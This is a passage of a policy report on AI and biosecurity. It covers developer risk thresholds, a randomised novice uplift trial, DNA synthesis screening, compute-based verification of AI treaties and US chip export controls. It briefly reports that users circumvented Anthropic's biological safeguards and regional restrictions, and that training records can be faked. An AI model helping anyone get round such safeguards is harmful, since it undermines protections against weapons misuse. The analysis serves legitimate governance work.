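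Developers do much of the practical work, testing their own models and deciding which results call for stronger safeguards. Even California's act leaves the choice of thresholds to them. Government institutes also test some models, usually by agreement with the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reached the High level if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reached Critical if, among other things, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High since July 2025, at first as a precaution. It did so again in the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which reports on the model's tests and safeguards.

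Anthropic has used stronger safeguards since May 2025, when it could not rule out that a new model would help people with basic scientific training produce known weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Significant help to a capable group was therefore not enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic set this threshold itself. It may be sensible, but no treaty body or legislature has endorsed it.

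Outside checks have begun on a small scale. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and called its review the first of its kind. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a public agency. Such a law would give a government a direct way to carry out its treaty duty, but would apply only to developers under its authority.

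AI companies find it as hard as treaty inspectors do to judge the purpose of biological research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had used its models in ways that got round biological safeguards, including restrictions on access from certain regions. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that these users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. Fakti.bg's *The New Danger* says the report covered attempts that the company had identified and blocked. According to that article, Anthropic stressed that such research can serve both medical prevention and military purposes.

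### What a laboratory trial found

Experts disagree about how much current models would help a beginner. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, from July 2026, says that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. Written tests support that view, but a person can receive good instructions and still fail in the lab.

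In a randomised trial published in February 2026, the research group Active Site assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled a virology procedure. The main outcome was completing the core of the procedure, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group did, or about four people and five people respectively.

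These numbers are too small to rule out a real effect in either direction. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (considerable help). The trial is therefore good evidence that the models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it does little to show that they made no difference.

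The study also tested models from mid-2025, which were more than a year old by late 2026. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Newer models could reduce these errors, whereas better models might not have helped much if hands-on skill had been the only obstacle. Because the participants were novices, the result is weak evidence of how much AI would help trained scientists or a state programme.

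### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biological design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, and many laboratories buy their DNA from specialist suppliers. Screening these orders can prevent misuse whichever AI model the customer used, if any. The supplier's software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a match, staff check the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. He runs a DNA supplier and wants binding rules, partly because firms that skip screening save money and can win the orders that careful firms turn away.

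Screening orders for synthetic genes helps governments meet their duty to prevent the development of biological weapons, although neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the Biological Weapons Convention explicitly requires it. Technical standards can define what adequate screening involves. ISO 20688-2, a voluntary standard for producing synthetic genes published in 2024, includes biosecurity screening.

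Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as a private initiative. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies developed screening software for voluntary use in the following years. In 2024 the White House required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, part of the US health department. The Trump administration ordered the framework revised or replaced in May 2025 and issued the new policy on 5 November 2026.

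NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, expects the policy to take full effect in October 2027. From then on, recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

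The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, will write the technical standards and test the screening systems by attacking them. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Like nuclear safeguards, the policy combines a standard, a test and a penalty, but one government controls all three.

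Its coverage is incomplete, since privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes experts who raised further problems. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that people could evade a rule that sets a minimum sequence length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out machines already in use and other ways of altering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted whether NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time.

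AI also makes matching less reliable. A designer might change a sequence so much that it no longer resembles a known threat but keeps its dangerous function. The legal ban covers any agent held for a hostile purpose, but the software detects only what its makers designed it to detect, which is the same weakness as in the CWC's lists. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends building on NIST's tests of what screening systems can detect and aligning national rules with ISO standards.

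She also expects trade to spread screening further than diplomacy would. If foreign suppliers had to screen to sell in the United States, many might apply the same process to all their customers. That would require a law broader than current policy, and NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into one that covers every supplier in the American market. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes one Senate proposal that would add audits and adversarial tests. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

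Even ambitious screening targets would leave some suppliers open to misuse. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, up to 28 per cent of all suppliers could still miss a dangerous order. For that reason, Monrad and colleagues want to keep buyers from learning which suppliers are weak. This secrecy makes sense against criminals, but it would complicate an international agreement, because governments would have to show one another that their suppliers pass the tests without revealing which ones fail.

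## Checking compliance with limits on AI development

States have not agreed on any limit to the power of the AI models that their companies may train. If they did, each government would want proof that the others were complying, because holding back alone would give its rivals an advantage. Researchers have started to work out how inspectors could supply that proof. Most of their proposals draw on nuclear arms control, where a check thorough enough to convince one side may reveal information that the other needs to keep secret.

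### When states accept limits on weapons

Most military competition goes on without agreed limits on weapons. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They conclude that a limit is most likely to succeed when states find it both desirable and feasible.

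The desirability of arms control depends on the balance between a weapon's military value and its horror, which includes the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians and the instability it creates. Military value usually counts for more. Nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep their far more destructive nuclear weapons because no other weapon gives them the same advantage. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted partly because armies gave up little, since they may still use lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily.

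A limit is feasible if states can understand, obey and check it, and if it doesn't need too many of them to join. Early rules required submarine crews to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship. Surfacing left submarines vulnerable to even lightly armed ships, and the restraint did not last. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities, but this restraint collapsed after German crews hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in return.

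Whether a rule is legally binding seems to make little difference to whether states comply with it. They comply mainly because they expect the other side to retaliate in kind if they don't. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, cites a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A government can respond only to a breach it knows about, so this restraint depends on each side being able to detect the other's violations.

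AI does not fit these conditions well. Governments expect it to be militarily valuable, though nobody yet knows how valuable. It is also a general-purpose technology like electricity, so banning it from armed forces would be like banning industry in the nineteenth century. Scharre and Lamberth think states could still limit particular uses, but they warn that a ban's wording can leave gaps. States had banned gas released from projectiles before the First World War, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the text did not forbid. Scharre and Lamberth think bans on new technology are more likely to last when they prohibit weapons by their purpose, as the ban on lasers intended to blind does. Inspectors cannot measure purpose, but they may be able to measure the computing power that goes into a model, so many proposals for AI rely on a technical limit despite this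 record.

### What inspection gives away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. It must make a state's weapons visible enough to assure the other side, but not so visible that the state becomes less secure. An inspector who confirms that a base holds only permitted missiles also learns where they are and how soldiers guard them. Vaynman argued in a seminar, described in the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, that such information can reveal other capabilities or targets. A deal is possible only if each side can safely allow as much inspection as the other needs for proof. Otherwise, both states go on arming even if a limit would leave both better off.

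Compliance is harder to check when a technology also has civilian uses. As Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*, states may want to restrain a military use without giving up valuable civilian ones. But if the permitted and banned items look alike, inspectors have to examine both closely, which exposes more secrets.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how much work it can take to distinguish permitted weapons from banned ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of land-based missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. NTI's *INF Treaty* describes it as the first treaty to reduce nuclear arms instead of capping them. The Soviet Union kept assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, at a plant in Votkinsk. One stage of the SS-25 looked like a stage of the SS-20. The Soviets described the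 permitted missiles as "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable" with the banned ones, according to an inspection history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

The treaty let the United States station up to 30 inspectors at the plant, but they could not reliably tell the missiles apart by eye. They set up CargoScan, an X-ray machine that, according to FAS, took images of missile railcars leaving the plant. Lifflander (2015) wrote in The Moscow Times that a missile left in March 1990 while the two sides were still arguing over whether the machine was ready. The dispute was narrow and technical, but the American secretary of state, James Baker, intervened personally, in what the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as probably the highest-level complaint in the treaty's history. Negotiators then agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns and still let inspectors use the machine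 to tell the missiles apart. FAS reports that it was working by the end of the month, when the treaty had been in force for almost two years.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors under the INF Treaty also used a neutron detector. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so their radiation differed, and inspectors could tell them apart without opening a missile. One study of the treaty, covered in Hatz's review, concludes that engineers should make restricted AI systems distinguishable from permitted ones so that inspectors can measure the difference.

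At present, states would have little way to verify limits on autonomous weapons, because autonomy depends on software that a state can change after an inspection. CNAS suggests limiting things that other states can see, for instance by banning all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones, or by agreeing on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels. A large model in training has no visible behaviour to regulate, but it needs many chips, so proposals for limits on AI development concentrate on hardware.

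### What inspectors would have to establish

The most detailed scheme so far comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at the American institute RAND and elsewhere, who drew on existing studies and 18 interviews with experts. It covers rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each government or company would first declare what chips it has and what it used them for. Inspectors would then have four tasks:

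- confirm that the declared training or use took place as described;
- test whether the declared models, data and code comply with the rules;
- confirm that the declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work;
- confirm that no large undeclared data centres or collections of chips exist.

A violator needs only one gap in verification, so the system is about as effective as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a sensible violator would hide a data centre, and the system would be about 20 per cent effective. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four tasks by different means: security features inside chips, devices that read traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national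 intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers much of the same material and gives more attention to physical inspection.

### How much hardware a violation needs

The number of chips that inspectors must be able to find depends on the limit. Suppose that an agreement prohibits training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act. A chip rarely works at its full rated speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data, so the calculation includes the share of that speed actually used:

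chip-days = training compute ÷ (chip speed × share used × 86,400 seconds)

With chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 per cent use, the answer is about 290,000 chip-days, or some 2,900 chips for 100 days. Faster chips and better engineering reduce it quickly:

| Chip speed (FLOP per second) | Share used | Chip-days for 10^25 FLOP | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 40% | 289,000 | 2,900 |
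| 2 × 10^15 | 40% | 145,000 | 1,450 |
| 5 × 10^15 | 40% | 58,000 | 580 |
| 5 × 10^15 | 50% | 46,000 | 460 |

A violator could also use fewer chips for longer. A thousand of the slowest chips in the table would finish in about 290 days.

Better training methods also weaken the limit. If researchers learn to produce an equally capable model with a quarter of the computation, the training run needs only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. About 115 of the fastest chips could complete it in 100 days at 50 per cent utilisation. The run would comply with the treaty even though the model had the capability that worried the negotiators.

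Raising the limit as chips improve would keep violations large enough to find, but it would permit models that the original limit ruled out. Lowering it would require inspectors to check ever smaller computing facilities. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement of this kind could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see such an agreement as a way to oversee the newest and most powerful models, so that governments can understand a new capability and prepare defences before it spreads. States could gain more time by restricting chip production or costly research into better algorithms, but the drawbacks would be large.

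A high limit is much easier to check. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 290,000 of the slowest chips for 100 days. If each chip and its cooling drew one kilowatt, the run would need 290 megawatts, as much as a large industrial plant. The 10^25 run would need about 3 megawatts, so a violator could hide it in an ordinary commercial building.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

A chip inventory would work much like nuclear material accounting. Inspectors would record each chip as it left the factory and track its owner and location until it was destroyed. The small number of factories makes this practical. Inspectors could also check a random sample instead of every chip. If a state declared 100,000 chips and had secretly moved 3,000 of them, enough for the run in the first row of the table, inspectors who asked to see 100 chosen at random would find at least one missing about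 95 per cent of the time. To detect a diversion of 300 chips with the same confidence, they would need a sample of about 1,000.

Sampling works only for chips in the inventory. Factories had sold millions before any inventory existed, and smugglers have moved some across borders, so inspectors would have to trace old sales from surviving records. They would also need access to chip factories, some of which belong to the states under inspection. An inventory reveals how much computing power a country has, which its government may consider sensitive, but not anyone's models or code. Baker and colleagues point out that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk that the other side would target them.

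Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install tamper-evident cameras to show whether anyone later removed any chips. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could begin this immediately because it requires access but no new technology. Inspectors could also examine a building's plans and visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. The host country could escort inspectors to protect other secrets on the site. Even after counting every chip, inspectors would not know what the chips were computing.

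Satellite images can show construction and waste heat, but they cannot reliably find a small data centre underground or inside another kind of building. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several places, which reduces the need for a single large site. For both reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

New chips could report their own location. Servers at known places would send the chip a message and time its signed reply. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. The method gives only a general location, which protects the owner's secrets, and nobody has to enter the building. It fails if someone extracts the chip's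 secret signing key, because another device could then answer from the approved place. Preventing that would probably require more secure chips than today's.

### Devices inside and beside the chips

Security features inside the chips could show inspectors what the chips were computing. One feature, secure boot, allows a chip to run only approved system software. That software could keep a signed log of the chip's work, so that inspectors would notice if anyone changed the log. Another, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted while an agreed program uses it. A developer could use this to let inspectors test a model without giving them a copy, and the program would report only whether the model passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with the AI company Anthropic and the software group OpenMined.

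This approach could partly relieve the conflict between proving compliance and keeping secrets, because a computer can carry out a test and reveal only the result. A human inspector at a missile base can't forget what else they saw there. However, the developer has to trust the chip with its most valuable secrets, including the model's weights, and the inspectors have to trust a chip that the other side may have designed or made.

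Existing chips cannot be trusted that far against a determined government. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this type. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Some flaws are in the hardware itself, so removing them would mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This layer would give inspectors the most detailed evidence, but it may take the longest to make reliable.

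Separate devices avoid some of these problems. Engineers can add them to existing chips, keep them simple and let both sides examine the design. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips, and a secure computer checks whether it matches the declared work. The tap could expose code and data if someone tampered with it, and it is useless if the traffic is encrypted and inspectors have no key. To see all the traffic between chips, engineers would have to redesign hardware that manufacturers package with the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version, a secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone interferes, would take less than two years to design and test. Baker and colleagues were more cautious in 2025, listing the taps and the method for analysing their data as unsolved problems.

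Inspectors could make do with a cruder measure, a limit on how much data can leave a group of chips. During training, chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Sending text to a thousand users takes less than a megabyte per second. A connection limited to 10 megabytes per second could therefore carry the text easily, but it would need more than five hours to send one set of corrections, and training requires thousands of these exchanges.

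Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so few secrets would be at risk. Faster chips would weaken this arrangement, and so would training methods that exchange data less often. A single group could pass 10^25 FLOP in about a year at the chip speed and utilization in the table's last row.

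Inspectors would use sensors to record electricity use, heat or electromagnetic signals, then compare the readings with the declared work. This exposes fewer secrets than a tap, since a power reading contains no code, but it is less precise. Suppose a site runs 100,000 chips of the slowest type in the table for 100 days, so that the operator must account for 10 million chip-days. If the inspectors' estimate is accurate only to within 3 per cent, 300,000 chip-days could go undetected, which is enough for a 10^25 run. With the fastest chips at 50 per cent use, the error would have to be below half a per cent to detect a run of that size. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at plants that handle a lot of plutonium, but the quantity they must detect stays the same, while the number of chip-days needed for a run falls as manufacturers release faster chips.

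A power reading also cannot show whether the declared model is the one the chips produced. To allow a check, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on a secure computer that both sides trust, and compare the results with the saved copies. Researchers have found ways to fake such records, so the inspectors would need further tests. No such shared computer yet exists for a treaty.

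The sensors are simple, but precise accounting might require one for every chip, meaning millions of sensors. Readings will sometimes be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors respond in steps, from a request for an explanation up to a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. Chips that need a licence to run could enforce such a shutdown automatically, though whoever controlled the licences could misuse them.

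### Asking the people who do the work

Governments could gather evidence from employees with little technical preparation. In a whistleblower programme, employees would see parts of what their employer had declared and regularly meet inspectors in person, so an honest employee could report a false statement without having to seek anyone out. Rewards and anonymity would encourage employees to report. In interviews, by contrast, inspectors look for contradictions between the accounts of people who may not intend to reveal anything. The main risk to secrets is that an employee says too much. An agreed list of questions can reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

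A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is about 94 per cent. With 20 people, it falls to 18 per cent. A government planning a violation would therefore choose a few loyal people, watch them closely and perhaps threaten their families. AI systems that take over research work would also reduce the number of people involved. More reliable lie detection could strengthen interviews, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

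Intelligence agencies can look for violations without another state's consent by using informants, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. They have done so for decades, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. States are unlikely to give such powers to an international body, so small countries would have to rely on what larger ones chose to tell them. A state may also find it hard to prove an accusation in public without exposing its source.

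Evidence from people can strengthen the technical layers, since a state that wants to alter chips or fake sensor readings needs engineers to do it, and those engineers could report it. But an extra layer adds protection only if it catches violations that the others miss. Two methods that each miss half of all violations will together miss a quarter if their failures are independent, but still half if they always fail at the same time, for example because the same corrupt official can disable both.

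For an agreement in the near future, chip counts, site visits and human sources are the most realistic methods. Together they might be good enough to check a limit so high that breaking it would take hundreds of thousands of chips and several hundred people. They would be much less dependable for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because checking it requires accurate accounting and good control over old chips. None of them covers small-scale use of a model that someone has already trained or stolen.

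### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of the practical experience of verifying nuclear arms control carries over to AI, although critics of the comparison point to real differences. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies several shared problems: inspectors must check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, expect deception from well-resourced states and keep track of dual-use items across a whole country. Tamper-evident cameras, escorted visits and random samples help in both fields. It also helps in both to have inspectors report violations and governments decide on the punishment.

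Fujimoto and Benz note that independent experts can check the evidence from nuclear inspections, such as a radiation reading or satellite photograph, against objective standards. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have made progress, but other experts do not yet accept their findings as conclusive. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime.

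Another difference is that private companies lead in AI. McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that many of the experts a government would consult therefore have a financial interest in the answer. The US government also hesitates to regulate the companies whose success it regards as a source of military power. The IAEA inspects commercial nuclear plants, so private ownership does not make verification impossible, but a treaty would require governments to impose inspections on firms with considerable political influence.

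The usual reply is Baker's argument, reported in the first section, that governments can avoid the hardest problems by checking hardware. This is convincing for a rule about quantity. Inspectors can check whether a country has used more than a certain amount of computing without understanding the model, much as they can check whether it has enriched more than a certain amount of uranium. The argument is less convincing for a rule about what a model can do, such as a requirement that every powerful model pass a test for help with biological weapons. Trusted hardware could prove that the right model was tested, but not that the test was a good one, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of testing models immature. Checking hardware therefore leaves the hardest question to the people who write the rule, who must choose an amount of computing or a test that corresponds to real danger and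 revise it often.

States' reluctance to be inspected may prove a greater obstacle than technology. Baker judged in 2023 that states would be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they considered AI a lower security priority, though this could change as the risks became more pressing. The early nuclear record is discouraging. According to a study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and each gained from stopping the spread of the weapons. A country with fewer chips could object to a limit on training compute for the same reason the Soviet Union rejected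 the Baruch Plan, particularly if the leading country had already trained its most powerful models.

Nuclear arms control also began without intrusive inspections. The American and Soviet agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other national means of monitoring, and American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk only in the following decade. In a later book, Vaynman finds that rivals tend to reach agreements when domestic political change makes the future uncertain. Rivals that already had an informal understanding accept light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a risk on intensive verification. The United States and China seem closer to the second group, so an agreement between them would require the verification methods that are least ready.

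Both reports on AI verification therefore urge governments to develop the technology before negotiations begin. Baker and colleagues recommend running trial programmes with companies and paying people to try to defeat the equipment. Scher and Thiergart want early work on secure processors, shared data centres and the tracking of existing chips, because each could take years. Verification equipment can cause disputes even after both governments have ratified a treaty, as a single X-ray machine did at the Votkinsk factory.

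## Export controls on chips, models and knowledge

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to the chips that train AI models. These controls are already in force and carry penalties, unlike the inspections that researchers have proposed for an AI treaty. But one country imposes them on another, whereas the parties to a treaty agree to its limits, and this difference affects how useful the controls could be to an agreement.

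### From control list to end-use check

Suppose an American supplier wants to send 500 AI chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia. It first looks for the product on the control list, which describes goods by their technical properties. The entry for advanced AI chips, numbered 3A090, uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

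A chip that performs 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 36,000. Since October 2023 the entry has covered chips that score 4,800 or more, and some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area.

The supplier then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use, since any of these can trigger a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system within the US Commerce Department, keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies. If the sale needs a licence, officials from several departments review the application. They can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale.

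After delivery, American officials may carry out an end-use check, in which they visit the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used for the declared purpose. These checks require the host government's consent. Under a policy of October 2022, BIS can put a company on a warning list if its government prevents a check for 60 days, and start moving it to the Entity List after another 60 days. Like the supply rules in the nuclear treaty, this gives a country a commercial reason to admit inspectors. However, officials can visit only a small share of buyers, and someone can move a chip the day after a visit.

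American export controls still apply after the first sale. For example, a Malaysian company that buys controlled chips may need a licence to resell them to another country or to another firm in Malaysia.

### Agreeing on lists with and without Russia

A control achieves little if the buyer can get the same product from another country, so exporting states try to control the same things. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, maintains common lists of weapons and dual-use goods for its 42 members, which include the United States, Russia, Japan, India and most EU countries, but not China. The arrangement is not a treaty. National experts propose changes to the lists, the members adopt them by consensus, and each government then writes them into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Members notify one another of some of the sales they refuse, but another member may still approve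 the same sale.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule gives Russia a veto over lists that other members use to restrict sales to Russia. Western governments blame Russia for blocking additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, including controls on quantum computers and chipmaking technology. Several members, such as Britain, France, Spain and Japan, responded by adopting closely matching national controls. In September 2024 the United States did the same and exempted many exports of these items to countries with equivalent rules. In 2025 the EU expanded its common control list to include items that Wassenaar had failed to adopt.

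A still smaller group controls chipmaking equipment, because a few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make the most advanced tools. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own restrictions in 2023 after talks with Washington. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that under the Match Act, proposed in Congress, American officials would negotiate with allies for a period and then apply US controls to foreign companies. These groups can act without Russia's consent, but they have no obvious place for China, which an agreement on AI would need to include.

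### American controls in December 2026

BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 suppliers needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. The Trump administration has licensed some sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China, but not of the more advanced Blackwell generation. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there.

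Chinese companies could still rent the chips they were unable to buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers over the internet. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

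The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the requirement for those five countries if the parties file reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only preapproved companies.

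| Shipment of advanced American AI chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| To any buyer in China | Yes |
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | Yes |
| To a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| To an American company in Malaysia, for its own use | No, subject to reports |
| To a German data centre that rents Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
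| To a German data centre that only runs a Chinese shop's product recommendations | No |

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre begins serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence. A data centre already doing so must get one within 90 days of the rule taking effect if it wants to continue. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a refusal to provide this information is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

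The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. At 16 bits per operation, the threshold is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed, a customer just under the threshold would need about 386 days for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10^26. Such a customer could therefore still train models that European law presumes to be highly capable, but training much larger ones at a single rented site would be impractical. Combining several sites doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres that share work.

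Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bureau now argues that the rentals have been illegal since October 2023, when it barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but a court could reject that reading.

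Congress may soon add three further measures through the annual defence bill: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or another form of monitoring. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include all three, but neither chamber had yet passed the final package.

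Controls on the models themselves have moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a licence requirement for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those whose weights are not published. The Trump administration never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule formally removed the control on weights. The United States thus controls the chips used to produce a model more tightly than the model's weights, although the weights are far easier to copy. A control on weights would not by itself have covered ordinary use, because someone who queries a model over the internet receives only its answers.

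### When sharing knowledge is an export

Under American rules, anyone who reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it can happen in a conversation or on a laboratory tour. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to refugees, so two Chinese citizens in the same laboratory may have different access if one has a green card and the other a student visa.

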